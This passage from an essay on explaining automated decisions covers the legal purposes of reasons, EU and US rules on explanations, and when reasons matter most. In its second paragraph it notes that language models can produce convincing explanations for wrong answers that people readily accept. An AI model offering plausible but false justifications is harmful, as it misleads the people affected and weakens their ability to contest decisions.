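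Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are more pessimistic about the explanations currently given to people affected by a model's decision. They identify four purposes that reasons serve in law. Having to give reasons makes a judge or official think more carefully. Reasons help people to challenge decisions, and giving them shows respect for people as agents who can understand and criticise what others do to them. Reasons also make decisions easier to accept, which strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

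The prospect of having to explain a decision, or of being judged by peers, doesn't make an algorithm more careful. A chart of its most important inputs gives an expert a clue to follow up, but it may mean nothing to the person who was refused a loan, and a lender may prefer to keep its explanation vague. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also question whether a machine's explanation can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. They conclude that the only purpose current explanations serve is to strengthen authority. That is dangerous, because language models can produce convincing explanations for wrong answers, and people are more willing to comply with a computer's request when it comes with an empty justification.

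Their case is weakest on whether giving reasons improves decisions. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rewarding a reward model for good reasons as well as correct verdicts can make its verdicts more accurate. A duty to give reasons also affects which model people choose. A bank that has to tell Lucie why it refused her has a motive to avoid a model that relies on her Twitter followers.

### Legal duties to give reasons

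Explanations also matter after something has gone wrong. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes trustworthy systems, which give users good reasons to accept an output as correct, from accountable ones, which let people assign blame if it is wrong. At the time, scholars still disputed whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

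In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

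This is a right to an explanation, so the assessor has to describe what it actually did. A plausible argument for the refusal would not be enough. But the court linked the right to another part of the GDPR, which allows people to contest certain automated decisions and have a person intervene. Someone who contests a decision is asking for a justification, and she can use the explanation to work out what to contest.

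Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit, jobs and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Those elements could include its grounds, but the article doesn't require the organisation to show that those grounds were good.

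According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk. In practice, the right will therefore probably start in December 2027 too.

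American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or tell the applicant that she can request them. If Lucie's bank were American, it couldn't just say that she had failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice may list "length of residence" without saying that she had lived there too briefly.

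The American rule therefore requires an explanation, although it uses the word "reasons". The lender doesn't have to show that length of residence is a fair basis for refusing anyone. The same Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and an accurate explanation can help reveal such discrimination.

### Where reasons matter most

A good record is most persuasive when people agree on what counts as success and can check it. Durán mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If experiments keep confirming its predictions, a biologist has good grounds to believe the next one about a similar protein, even if nobody can say how the program reached it. Success is much harder to define for an organ queue. People disagree about how far to favour the sickest patients over those who would live longest, and a model's record can't settle this because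 they would first have to agree on which rankings of patients count as correct.

Reasons also matter when a case differs from those in the record. Suppose dose-AI has an excellent record, but no patient in its trials had badly damaged kidneys. If the drug leaves the body through the kidneys and a doctor learns that the program doesn't account for kidney function, she knows not to trust its dose for a patient with failing kidneys. She couldn't learn this from the record. The record might be enough if her next hundred patients all resemble those in the trials.

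Finally, reasons matter when someone is entitled to challenge the result. Babic and colleagues think it would make no sense to justify every prediction of a program that trades shares at high speed. They see a much stronger case for justifying decisions that allocate medical care or other scarce resources, and for decisions in between they suggest giving a justification on request. Edith should be able to challenge the decision about her benefit. If the official tells her only that the model is right 99 times in 100, she can only answer that it may be wrong about her, but if she learns that it refused her because her husband is an out-patient, she can dispute that with the letter from the ward.
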